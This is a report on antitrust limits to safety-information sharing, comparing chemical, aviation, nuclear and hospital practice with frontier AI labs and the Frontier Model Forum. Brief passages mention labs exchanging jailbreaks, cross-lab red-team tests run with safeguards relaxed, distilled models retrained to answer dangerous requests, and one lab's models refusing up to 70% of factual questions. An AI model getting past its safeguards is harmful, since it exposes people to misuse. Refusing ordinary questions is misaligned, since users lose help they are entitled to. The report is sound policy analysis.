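The Chlorine Institute, a trade association for companies that make and handle chlorine, warns its members that courts have applied boycott law to associations that refused to admit a company or expelled one. It advises that any restriction should be reasonably related to the association's goals, exclude no more than necessary and come with procedural safeguards against arbitrary decisions. In practice, this means having written criteria that an outsider can check and giving the company a hearing before people who do not compete with it.

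The law does not strictly require a hearing. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled an office-supplies retailer without one. The Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A hearing therefore matters most for a body like INPO, which has no substitute, but it helps any organization show that a decision was about safety.

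According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, commit to at least three years of funding and show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale. It must also have safety reviews that could lead it to delay or suspend a model's release. Each company decides alone when to delay a release, which reduces the antitrust risk of this requirement.

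Some of the criteria are easy to check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. The required "proven commitment" to safety is easier to dispute. Representatives of the members sit on the Forum's board, and if they decide on applications, companies will be judging their own competitors. The Forum does not appear to have published a way to appeal.

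### From the agenda to the minutes

The American Chemistry Council sends every agenda to its lawyers for approval before anyone else gets it, and IATA's lawyers review every presentation in advance. The Chlorine Institute's *Antitrust Guidelines for CI Meetings* (2025) require lawyers to approve an agenda only when the meeting may touch on sensitive issues, but the institute tells members not to attend any meeting without one. Without an agenda, a discussion of a failed pump can easily drift into how much output the plant lost. A plaintiff could also describe an unexplained meeting of competitors as an opportunity to conspire.

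In 1981 the council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), also controlled who met. It organised committees by function rather than by product. Transport specialists from across the industry have less to collude about than companies that make the same plastic. The CMA normally limited committees on a single product to two years.

Many associations open meetings with a short antitrust statement, and the American Chemistry Council gives everyone at the meeting a copy of its checklist. These reminders make it harder for a member to plead ignorance and give the association some evidence that it tried to obey the law. They are probably the weakest safeguard, since people tend to stop listening to a warning they hear at every meeting. The agenda in CCPS's *Global Technical Steering Committee Member WebEx* (2020) began with a welcome and a five-minute "safety moment" rather than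 a separate antitrust item, though the speaker may have given a reminder during the welcome.

The main rules bar certain subjects. AIChE forbids discussion of prices or pricing methods. The American Chemistry Council also forbids members to discuss an individual company's costs, production, capacity, inventories, bids or product plans, and IATA forbids airlines to reveal plans to add or cut capacity. These rules aim to prevent price fixing and agreements to limit output. A court can find such an agreement without a signed document, and AIHA's *Antitrust Guidelines* warn occupational hygienists that a "gentleman's agreement" is enough. IATA explains that it restricts information as well as agreements because a court may infer an agreement from an exchange of information. Its rules also apply during breaks and social events. Airlines may still discuss information that is already public or that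 IATA's competition lawyers have approved.

Associations differ on when a lawyer must attend. The American Chemistry Council requires a staff member at every meeting. In 1981 the chief lawyer of the Chemical Manufacturers Association decided which meetings needed a lawyer as well, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers requires one only when members discuss costs. A lawyer can stop a risky conversation before it becomes an agreement. But a lawyer's presence does not make the conversation privileged, because attorney-client privilege covers requests for legal advice, not everything a lawyer overhears.

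A member who hears something improper has to react, because silence can look like consent. The American Chemistry Council tells company representatives to protest, and to leave if the discussion continues. *Antitrust Compliance*, guidance on the American Concrete Institute's website, advises warning the group first and then leaving in a way that everyone notices, which it calls the "noisy exit". In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a company can withdraw from a conspiracy by acting against its aims and making this known to the other members. Someone who leaves quietly may therefore have trouble proving withdrawal. AIChE also requires participants to report any violation they know of or suspect.

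PLASTICS (2025), the plastics industry's trade association, tells members that the minutes are the legal record of a meeting and that members should correct any mistakes in them. It also warns against colloquial phrases such as "only game in town", which a plaintiff might present as a boast about market power. The Chlorine Institute wants the minutes to describe every action taken.

The Chlorine Institute also forbids members to use AI tools to record, transcribe or take notes of meetings, although its staff may record them if they announce it. The institute gives no reason for the ban. One likely worry is that a company would have a separate record, including jokes and transcription errors, that the institute's lawyers had never seen. But a complete transcript could help innocent members, and would probably persuade a court more than minutes edited by a lawyer.

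Rules also limit what members may do with the information after the meeting. CANSO bars commercial, competitive, punitive and litigation uses of shared safety data, much as ASIAS does. In industry studies and safety forums, a provider may present its own data and de-identified figures for the group, but needs permission to reveal another provider's data. These limits reduce the risk that a safety exchange will help competitors coordinate.

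The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out similar limits for AI companies. Members may share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use it only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluating models for safety risks and preparing for incidents. A company might struggle to separate these purposes from ordinary product development, because the same engineers may work on both. The Forum has not explained how it checks that members comply.

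### Recommendations that members can refuse

Safety bodies usually present their recommendations as voluntary because Section 1 covers agreements. A company that receives advice can still decide whether, when and how to act, but a mutual promise to adopt a remedy is an agreement that a court can examine. IATA's rules also forbid agreements to punish a business for its "independent business judgment".

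A binding commitment can be legal. Responsible Care is still compulsory for members of the American Chemistry Council, according to its *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specifications*, and INPO's members must act on its most serious warnings. Such commitments are easier to defend when they set a minimum that any member may exceed, and much riskier when they set a date before which nobody will act, as the carmakers allegedly did with emission controls.

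### Five manufacturers and a failed valve

Suppose five companies make the same chemical, and a valve failure has stopped one company's plant. Its engineer describes the failure at a safety meeting, and representatives of the other four join the discussion. The table sorts ten possible remarks by antitrust risk.

| Remark | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The seal cracked because it became brittle in the cold." | Safe | It explains the hazard and reveals nothing about prices or output. |
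| "An ultrasound test finds the crack before the valve fails." | Safe | Each company can decide alone whether to use the test. |
| "We sent the broken seal to the manufacturer and reported the leak to the regulator." | Safe | It describes one company's past action and gives the manufacturer a chance to respond. |
| "It was a Model 40 from Smith Valves." | Doubtful | The others need the name to check their own plants, but it could cost the supplier sales. |
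| "We were down for nine days." | Doubtful | It shows how serious the failure was, but competitors could estimate the lost output. |
| "The repair cost us $400,000." | Doubtful | It may help to justify prevention, but it is one company's cost data. |
| "We will replace all of ours in June." | Doubtful | The decision is the company's own, but it may reveal a future shutdown and encourage others to wait. |
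| "We restart on the 14th." | Unsafe | Competitors could use the date to set prices or production while supply is short. |
| "Let's all stop buying from Smith until it fixes the seal." | Unsafe | This proposes a group boycott. |
| "Nobody should replace these until the regulator makes us." | Unsafe | This proposes an agreement to delay a safety improvement. |

The supplier's name is the hardest item to judge. The American Chemistry Council's checklist bars discussing suppliers in ways that might influence how companies treat them. Read literally, this rule would stop the engineer from naming the valve, because any honest report of a dangerous defect should influence buyers. AIChE's rule depends more on purpose, since it forbids discussions meant to keep a business out of a market. Another AIChE rule might cover suppliers more broadly. The TCA's *Guidelines for Conduct at Meetings*, for trucking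 companies, allow most subjects but warn against any suggestion of choosing suppliers together.

The engineer should probably give the valve's model number, the operating conditions and the evidence, but not say whether to keep buying it. The committee could ask the manufacturer to respond before it circulates the warning, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The Chlorine Institute forbids members to agree to consider excluding equipment from a recommendation if the equipment can be used safely for its intended purpose. If the valve fails only in the cold, for example, the committee should say so rather than advise against using it anywhere. Limiting the warning in this way would also make a complaint like Hydrolevel's less likely to succeed.

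All five companies might stop buying the valve after reading the warning. That would not prove a boycott, since companies often react the same way to the same bad news. But if they had discussed their purchasing plans at the meeting, a jury could more easily conclude that they had agreed to stop buying it.

The engineer can say the shutdown lasted "more than a week" instead of nine days, or leave out its length if the lesson doesn't depend on it. Under AIChE's rules, the engineer can't discuss the repair cost until a lawyer is present. Sharing that figure is riskier at the meeting, where everyone knows whose plant failed, than in CCPS's anonymous incident database.

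The ratings also depend on whether the information is already public. If the company has already announced its restart date, repeating it gives competitors no new information, and IATA's exception for public information would cover an equivalent remark by an airline. A promise at the meeting to postpone the restart would still be unsafe.

### What the rules achieve

Good meeting rules lower the risk that members will break the law, but they give no immunity if somebody does. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), businesses in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favour suppliers that contributed money to attract conventions to the city. Hilton's purchasing agent threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction even though the agent's manager had told him not to take part.

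Companies can also fake compliance. In the 1990s, manufacturers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, used a trade association as cover for fixing prices and drew up false agendas for their meetings. Agendas are therefore weak evidence of compliance unless they match what the companies did afterwards.

The records can help companies that behaved properly. If the minutes show that the five manufacturers discussed only the cause of the failure, and purchasing records show that each made its own decision at a different time, a boycott claim will look weak. That could save the manufacturers a great deal of money. An investigation or lawsuit can be costly even if it finds no violation, as ACP (2021), the clean power industry's association, warns its members. The Chlorine Institute points out that a court could forbid a company that breaks the law from having any contact with competitors, including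 contact that is otherwise lawful. Such an order could end the company's participation in safety meetings.

The rules protect competition but may do little for people who aren't at the meeting. CMA's predecessor adopted its principles for committees in the early 1960s and amended them in 1971, so some version was in force when chemical companies agreed in 1972 to keep the results of the vinyl chloride cancer experiments confidential.

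Meeting rules may also stop people from sharing useful information. The clearest sign is in CMA's 1981 guide for committee members, which acknowledged a large grey area between legal and illegal discussions and said the association's policy was to "keep far away from the doubtful zones". Members presumably avoided some lawful discussions as a result, but the guide does not record any safety lesson they missed.

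Recent evidence from AI companies is similar. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter collaboration even when it is clearly beneficial. The Frontier Model Forum says that fear of legal liability and uncertainty about what members may share can undermine an exchange. In June, its director asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). One expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agreed that legal fears could discourage useful cooperation but opposed an exemption.

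These are mostly predictions by people who want clearer rules, and no published study appears to measure how often participants in safety meetings avoid useful subjects. AI companies have still shared some information despite the fear. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

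Official guidance would help lawyers approve more discussion of safety. The federal agencies have asked for comments on whether to replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in 2024, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. Associations could loosen their rules without waiting for the agencies. AIChE and IATA let a lawyer clear some sensitive subjects, which probably loses fewer safety lessons than banning those subjects outright. But the lawyer has to be available when an engineer needs to identify a specific part, such as a valve.

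## Whether rivals compete on safety: airlines, utilities and AI labs

Rules for meetings determine what companies may tell one another about safety, but companies also need a reason to share anything useful. A common explanation for airlines' openness is that they don't compete on safety, so an airline loses nothing by helping a rival avoid a crash. If that is right, AI labs will find it easy to pool safety information only if they don't compete on safety either. Whether they do also affects their antitrust risk, since having little commercial stake in safety is one of the conditions that reduce it.

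### The airlines' norm

Higgins (2025) writes in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety. Higgins, who teaches aviation at the University of North Dakota, cites no record of the decision. Giovanni Bisignani, then head of the airlines' trade body, IATA, stated the norm more broadly: "There is no competition when it comes to safety." IATA (2010) published the remark when it announced an agreement with regulators to exchange safety data. Both men were arguing for cooperation, so airlines' advertising is better evidence of whether the norm exists.

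Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, notes that airlines rarely compare their safety records with those of rivals in their advertising. People in the industry consider it unseemly, and it might remind passengers of crashes and put them off flying altogether. Airlines hint at safety instead, for example by mentioning how experienced their mechanics are. After a crash, airlines typically withdraw their advertisements from newspapers and television, according to Marketplace's *When disasters happen all airlines are affected* (2015).

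The best-known exception to aviation's taboo against competing on safety came from a manufacturer. In 1999 Airbus, which was losing sales of its four-engine A340 to Boeing's twin-engine 777, ran an advertisement showing a jet over a stormy ocean. The caption said that passengers over the middle of the Pacific would want to be "in the middle of four engines". Aboulafia (2020) recalls in *The Aviation Industry Can’t Give In to the Temptation to Compete on Safety* that the advertisement deeply annoyed the airlines Airbus was trying to win over. More recently, the travel writer Gary Leff accused United's chief executive of breaking the taboo in *United Airlines CEO Breaks Century Old Taboo, Questions Future Of Safety*. Leff had also heard of airline sales teams disparaging rivals' safety, and suggested that staff turnover during the pandemic had weakened the norm.

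A formal agreement among airlines to keep quiet about safety would raise antitrust concerns, but airlines may not need one because each has its own reasons to stay quiet.

An airline that spent more on safety would struggle to charge for it because, as Savage explains, passengers can't tell which airline is safer. Crashes are too rare to reveal much about a particular airline, and the ones that happen often have unusual causes. If passengers could tell, two airlines on the same route should, in theory, want to differ on safety. The safer one could charge more and attract the passengers who care most about safety, while the other attracted bargain hunters. Both could then earn more than if they were equally safe and had to compete on price.

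Even a well-informed passenger would have little reason to pay more for a safer airline. Higgins puts the risk of dying as a passenger on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million, presumably per flight. Someone who valued avoiding death at $10 million would pay about ten cents to remove that risk. Many people fear flying more than the risk warrants and might pay more, but they would still have to know which airline was safer.

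Safety matters more where the differences are larger. Savage cites figures for 2000 to 2007 that put the risk of death per flight at about 1 in 14 million for airlines from countries such as Canada and Japan, and about 1 in 800,000 for airlines from the least safe group of developing countries. For the same passenger, that difference would be worth nearly $12 a flight. Savage therefore treats intercontinental routes where airlines from both groups compete as an exception to the norm. Another exception is routes where small regional jets compete with larger aircraft that passengers believe, rightly or wrongly, are safer.

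Competition can also reduce safety, even when airlines follow the norm of not selling safety against one another. An airline that is short of money can cut training or maintenance, and passengers may not notice for years. Savage describes a study by Nancy Rose of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin was one standard deviation below average, its estimated accident rate was 7.5% higher. The link held only for the small and medium-sized airlines in the sample.

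### Hostages and shared reputations

Nuclear utilities had a stronger reason to care about one another's safety. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees described how Three Mile Island convinced utility executives that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the owners of the best-run ones. Each company therefore had reason to help the weakest operators and to pressure them if they didn't improve.

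Camacho describes the same premise behind INPO's information sharing, and points to the damage that the 2011 accident at a Japanese company's Fukushima plant did in other countries. The accident helped halt an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and prompted Germany to phase out its reactors. Cheap natural gas also hurt the American revival.

King and Lenox, who studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, generalised this idea in a 2002 essay with Michael Barnett. They called an industry's shared standing a "reputation commons". Like a common pasture, it benefits every firm, and any firm can damage it. When outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones, they punish all of them for one firm's mistake. Firms can respond by raising standards across the industry. Alternatively, a careful firm can set itself apart, for example through certification, so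 that it has less reason to worry about its rivals' accidents.

Barnett and King tested the idea on American chemical companies in a 2008 paper. They found that an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry launched Responsible Care. Investors may have believed that the programme made members safer. They may also have expected it to protect the industry from regulation and public anger, regardless of its effect on safety.

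### When a firm gains from sharing

A simple condition combines these motives. Suppose a company knows something that could help a rival avoid an accident. Let p be the chance that sharing it prevents the accident. Let S be what the accident would cost the company through frightened customers, new regulation or higher insurance premiums. Let g be the profit the company would make from customers who left the rival.

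If the accident happens, the company loses S and gains g, so its net loss is S − g. Sharing avoids that loss with probability p, and is therefore worth p(S − g) on average. But the knowledge may also help the rival compete, which would cost the company c. The company gains from sharing when

p(S − g) > c.

If g is larger than S, the left side is negative. The company would then profit from its rival's accident, so it wouldn't gain from preventing it even if the knowledge had no commercial value.

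The table applies the condition to five cases. All the numbers are invented, and the money is in millions of dollars. The chance p is 2% in every case, so the other differences are easier to see.

| Company and knowledge | S | g | p(S − g) | c | Gains from sharing? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Monopoly utility: how to prevent a reactor accident | 500 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Airline: how to prevent a major crash | 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
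| Airline: how to prevent a minor incident | 5 | 10 | −0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| AI lab: a flaw that lets users bypass safeguards | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| AI lab: a training method that makes models safer and more useful | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | No |

The utility's decision is easy because it can't win its neighbour's customers. The airline gains much less from sharing, and would gain nothing if it expected a rival's crash to bring it $45 million in new business instead of $30 million. After the same accident, the AI lab would share the warning but not the training method, which is worth much more to competitors. It would share the method only if S were more than $6 billion. Asking whether an industry competes on safety is therefore too crude, since a company may willingly share a warning but keep the remedy secret.

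The condition leaves out what a company learns from others' reports. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a utility gains a lot when another plant's report lets it avoid one. If a pool admits only companies that contribute, the value of others' reports belongs on the left side of the condition. Companies can then gain from sharing even when they would profit from a rival's accident.

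The condition also assumes that companies consider only their own profits, though the engineers and managers making the decision may care about the people an accident would injure. It leaves out the risk of a lawsuit as well. Confidentiality can reduce that risk and the chance that customers will hold a report against the company that made it.

### Share prices after accidents

Economists have estimated the effect of accidents by comparing a company's share price afterwards with the price they would expect from movements in the rest of the market. For a company that had no part in the accident, the difference roughly measures g − S. If the share price is higher than expected, investors think the company will gain more from customers who switch than it loses from the damage to the industry. Economists can't work out the size of either effect from the share price alone.

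Most of the evidence is about air crashes, after which the airline involved usually loses value. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, cites a study of 138 disasters involving American carriers between 1962 and 2003. On average, the airlines' shares fell by 2.8% within one trading day of the news, while aircraft manufacturers' fell by 0.8%. An earlier study of 49 crashes by Chance and Ferris found an average fall of 1.2% on the day, according to Havelaar's student thesis reviewing the research. Chance and Ferris found no effect on the rest of the industry, which suggests that S and g were both small or cancelled each other out.

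Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, later tried to separate the two effects by measuring how much each airline's business overlapped with that of the airline that crashed. Close competitors should do better than airlines that fly elsewhere if passengers switch, while every airline should lose something if passengers become afraid of flying. They found evidence of both effects.

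*Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rival airlines lost value after disasters with many deaths but gained value after accidents with few. This fits the idea that a disaster makes people afraid of flying, while a minor accident makes them avoid only the airline involved.

Passenger data suggest that a crash has a small effect on demand for American airlines and a larger one in Taiwan. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found little or no loss of demand after crashes before Congress deregulated the airlines, and only weak signs of a loss afterwards. Savage puts their estimate of the loss for the airline involved at 10% to 15% of one month's traffic. In Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, an airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for about two and a half months. Demand for other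 airlines also fell temporarily, by 5%, so they lost more passengers to fear of flying than they gained from the airline that crashed.

Aircraft manufacturers provide the clearest example of rivals gaining from a competitor's safety problems. In *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) examined eight non-fatal events from the first half of 2024, including a door panel coming off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight and a critical report by accident investigators. Over the three days around each event, Boeing's shares fell by an average of 3.69% relative to the market, while Airbus's rose by 2.11% and Embraer's by 2.50%.

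The eight events are weaker evidence than they seem, because three of them took place on March 7, 8 and 11. Their three-day windows overlap, so the study counts some price movements more than once. Cró and colleagues used statistical tests designed for overlapping events, but these can't be used to determine which event moved the price. The direction is still believable, since Airbus gained and Boeing lost around all eight.

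The study found no significant effect across 55 airlines as a group, but airlines with a high share of Boeing aircraft lost 1.47%, while the rest gained 1.15%. Investors apparently judged airlines by the aircraft they flew. An airline can therefore have a large stake in the safety of a competitor that uses the same equipment, even if it would gain from that competitor's other mistakes. AI companies that build products on the same model may be in a similar position.

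Accidents at nuclear and chemical plants did more harm to other companies. Hill and Schneeweis found in 1983 that the Three Mile Island accident hurt the share prices of utilities with nuclear plants more than those of other utilities. Few utility customers could switch supplier, so investors were probably more worried about regulation and the cost of nuclear plants than about lost sales. Blacconiere and Patten reported in 1994 that shares in other chemical companies fell after the Bhopal accident. Companies that had already told investors more about their environmental record lost less, which suggests that a company can partly separate its reputation from its industry's.

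These results suggest that companies have the most reason to help one another prevent disasters, and the least reason to help with faults that embarrass only one of them. Safety pools mostly collect reports of minor events, but those reports are useful largely because they can prevent disasters. A company will be more willing to report a minor fault if its customers can't find out and switch to a rival, which is one reason pools remove names.

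### Signs that AI labs compete on safety

AI labs use safety to attract customers. Felstead notes that Anthropic describes itself as dedicated to building systems that people can rely on, and a business that gives a model access to its files has good reason to care about reliability. Unlike an airline passenger, the business can test some of what it is buying. For example, it can try to trick the model into revealing confidential data, then try the same on a rival model and compare the results. Savage's main explanation for the airline norm, that customers can't observe safety, is therefore weaker for this kind of failure.

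It is stronger for the catastrophes that most worry safety researchers. A customer can't easily measure the chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, and most of the victims would be other people, so few customers will pay much to reduce that risk. Labs may therefore compete on everyday reliability but have little commercial reason to compete on preventing catastrophes.

Methods for making a model safer can also make it a better product. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A lab that had kept such a method to itself would have had a considerable commercial advantage, so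 c would be very large in the sharing condition.

Testing also takes time that a lab could spend selling its model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, so the shorter tests were not necessarily worse. The same month, OpenAI said it might relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

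People who have left OpenAI describe similar pressure. Jan Leike, who had led its work on aligning advanced AI with human intentions, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". According to Felstead, another safety researcher who left said that even if one lab acts responsibly, rivals can cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to speed up. Former employees may be unusually critical, but OpenAI itself says in its charter that it is concerned that late-stage development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

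This pressure is more like the pressure on a struggling airline to cut maintenance than like Airbus's advertisement. It does not necessarily stop labs from sharing warnings, but it gives them more to lose by sharing anything that would shorten a rival's testing. For example, a lab that shared a faster way to check for dangerous capabilities might help a competitor release its next model sooner.

### Signs of a shared stake

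The public often judges AI as a whole rather than company by company. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. If one lab's model caused a disaster, worried voters would probably demand rules for every lab. S could then be very large, as it was for nuclear utilities.

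That evidence is indirect, because the survey did not ask what people would do after an accident. People might support stricter rules for the whole industry and still move their own business to a lab they trusted more. A minor failure might send customers to a rival, as investors expected after the Boeing incidents. There appears to be no published study of how one AI lab's safety failures affect its competitors' customers or share prices, so any estimate of S or g for AI is largely a guess.

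AI labs have already cooperated in ways that suggest sharing can be worthwhile. They have exchanged jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, and in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models. Higgins wrote in October 2025 that AI companies appeared to be pursuing safety individually, like the early aviation industry, but this understates how much they were cooperating.

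Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Each company could learn from the other's tests, and so could anyone else who read the results.

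An airline in the ASIAS data pool can't compare itself with a named rival, but the labs published comparisons that named both companies, and customers could use these to choose between them. The exercise may therefore have increased competition on safety. Companies can evidently cooperate on safety while still competing on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also continued to compete. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its models, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, so it was apparently willing to help a competitor with safety testing but not with building a competing product.

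Both companies tested only models that the public could already use. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. Commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well. Testing a released model reveals little that a competitor couldn't find out alone, but testing an unreleased one could reveal what its developer plans to sell and how good it will be. Antitrust lawyers also worry about competitors sharing that kind of information.

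OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed in 2024 to give the US government's AI safety institute access to models before release. That fits either explanation, because the institute isn't a competitor. A better test would be whether the labs still refused to run joint tests of unreleased models after the Justice Department said it had no objection. If they did, commercial secrecy would probably be the main obstacle.

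## Which protective conditions frontier AI labs have

The Justice Department does not appear to have told AI labs publicly that it would accept any form of safety cooperation, including joint tests of unreleased models. The labs cooperate anyway, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

### What the labs share

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum later, but it still has only six members. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any start-up or smaller developer.

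Members share information about vulnerabilities and jailbreaks but have been much more cautious about sharing information on distillation, which means training a model on another developer's model's answers. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed signs that Chinese labs were distilling their models on a large scale. Distillation costs the American labs money and can also defeat their safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block it, but the Chinese labs often release their distilled models for anyone to download, and users can cheaply retrain those models to answer dangerous requests.

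Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts, so companies could detect more by comparing them. But Meserole said that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

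The distinction between identifying and countering makes some legal sense. Comparing suspicious accounts is an exchange of information, and in 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to warn one another about contractors who obtained cement by fraud. Agreeing on which customers to cut off is riskier, because a customer who lost access by mistake could call the agreement a group boycott.

Cooperation became more public in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to restrain work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that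 Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airlines as a precedent. The airlines are a good precedent for sharing data but a poor one for slowing development, since neither CAST nor ASIAS decides how fast companies release products.

The three companies are also planning a standards body. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, they had discussed it before Amodei's essay and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. This government oversight is the feature of FINRA that matters most in an antitrust case, but the AI companies intend to start their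 body without it, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Federal and state oversight

An American company does not need a licence to train or release an AI model, and no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges this gap.

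The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models for risks such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI cannot order them to change or withhold a model.

A recent executive order also called for a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models. Labs may feel some pressure to agree. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Officials can thus restrict a release when they are worried enough, but these interventions are not a licensing system with published standards.

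State laws go further on reporting incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, is due to take effect in January 2027.

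### The labs compared with the four industries

Eight features help a safety pool work or avoid antitrust trouble. Each of the older industries has at least one in full, but AI labs have none in full.

| Condition | Nuclear | Aviation | Chemicals | Hospitals | AI labs, December 2026 | Source for AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little competition for customers | Partial, once nearly complete | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Just Security |
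| Licensing regulator | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Absent | Felstead |
| Government in the room | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent | Partial | Just Security |
| Confidentiality by statute | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Partial | California's 2026 law |
| Independent holder of data | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Frontier Model Forum |
| Immunity | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Just Security |
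| Full membership | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Just Security |
| Agreed incident categories | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | California's 2026 law |

Frontier AI labs sell similar products to the same businesses and consumers, and many customers can switch quickly. The labs have nothing like the exclusive territories that protected nuclear utilities. They are partly protected by having little commercial reason to compete on preventing catastrophes, though they do compete on everyday reliability.

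**A licensing regulator** can step in when a safety body's own efforts fail, though regulation does not exempt a company from the Sherman Act. INPO could take its assessment of a bad plant to the NRC, which had the power to close the plant. A regulator can also impose a limit that competitors would risk antitrust liability by agreeing on themselves. Felstead argues that if Congress required labs to stop development at specified danger thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

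**Government presence at meetings.** Federal officials mostly deal with the labs one at a time, whereas the FAA co-chairs CAST and hears what the airlines say to one another. CAISI's testing therefore does little to protect a meeting between labs. But it does let a lab show its model to the government without agreeing to anything with a competitor. If CAISI found a flaw that other models might share, it could warn their developers without revealing which model it had tested.

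The labs can't assume that officials will support them. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But it later dismissed as "moat-digging" their request for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

**Confidentiality by statute.** California's exemption restricts only what the state discloses. As with the aviation laws, a plaintiff could still ask a court to order the company to hand over its own copy. Information that a lab volunteers to CAISI probably also has some protection from federal freedom of information requests, for the same reason that INPO's reports did. Labs have no privilege like the one hospitals get when they report errors to a patient safety organization, so if one lab sends another an incident report, both may have to produce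 it in a lawsuit.

No independent body appears to collect and combine the labs' raw incident data, as MITRE does for the airlines. The Frontier Model Forum is a separate non-profit, but representatives of its members sit on its board. Combining the data would also conceal each company's contribution less well with six labs than it does with dozens of airlines.

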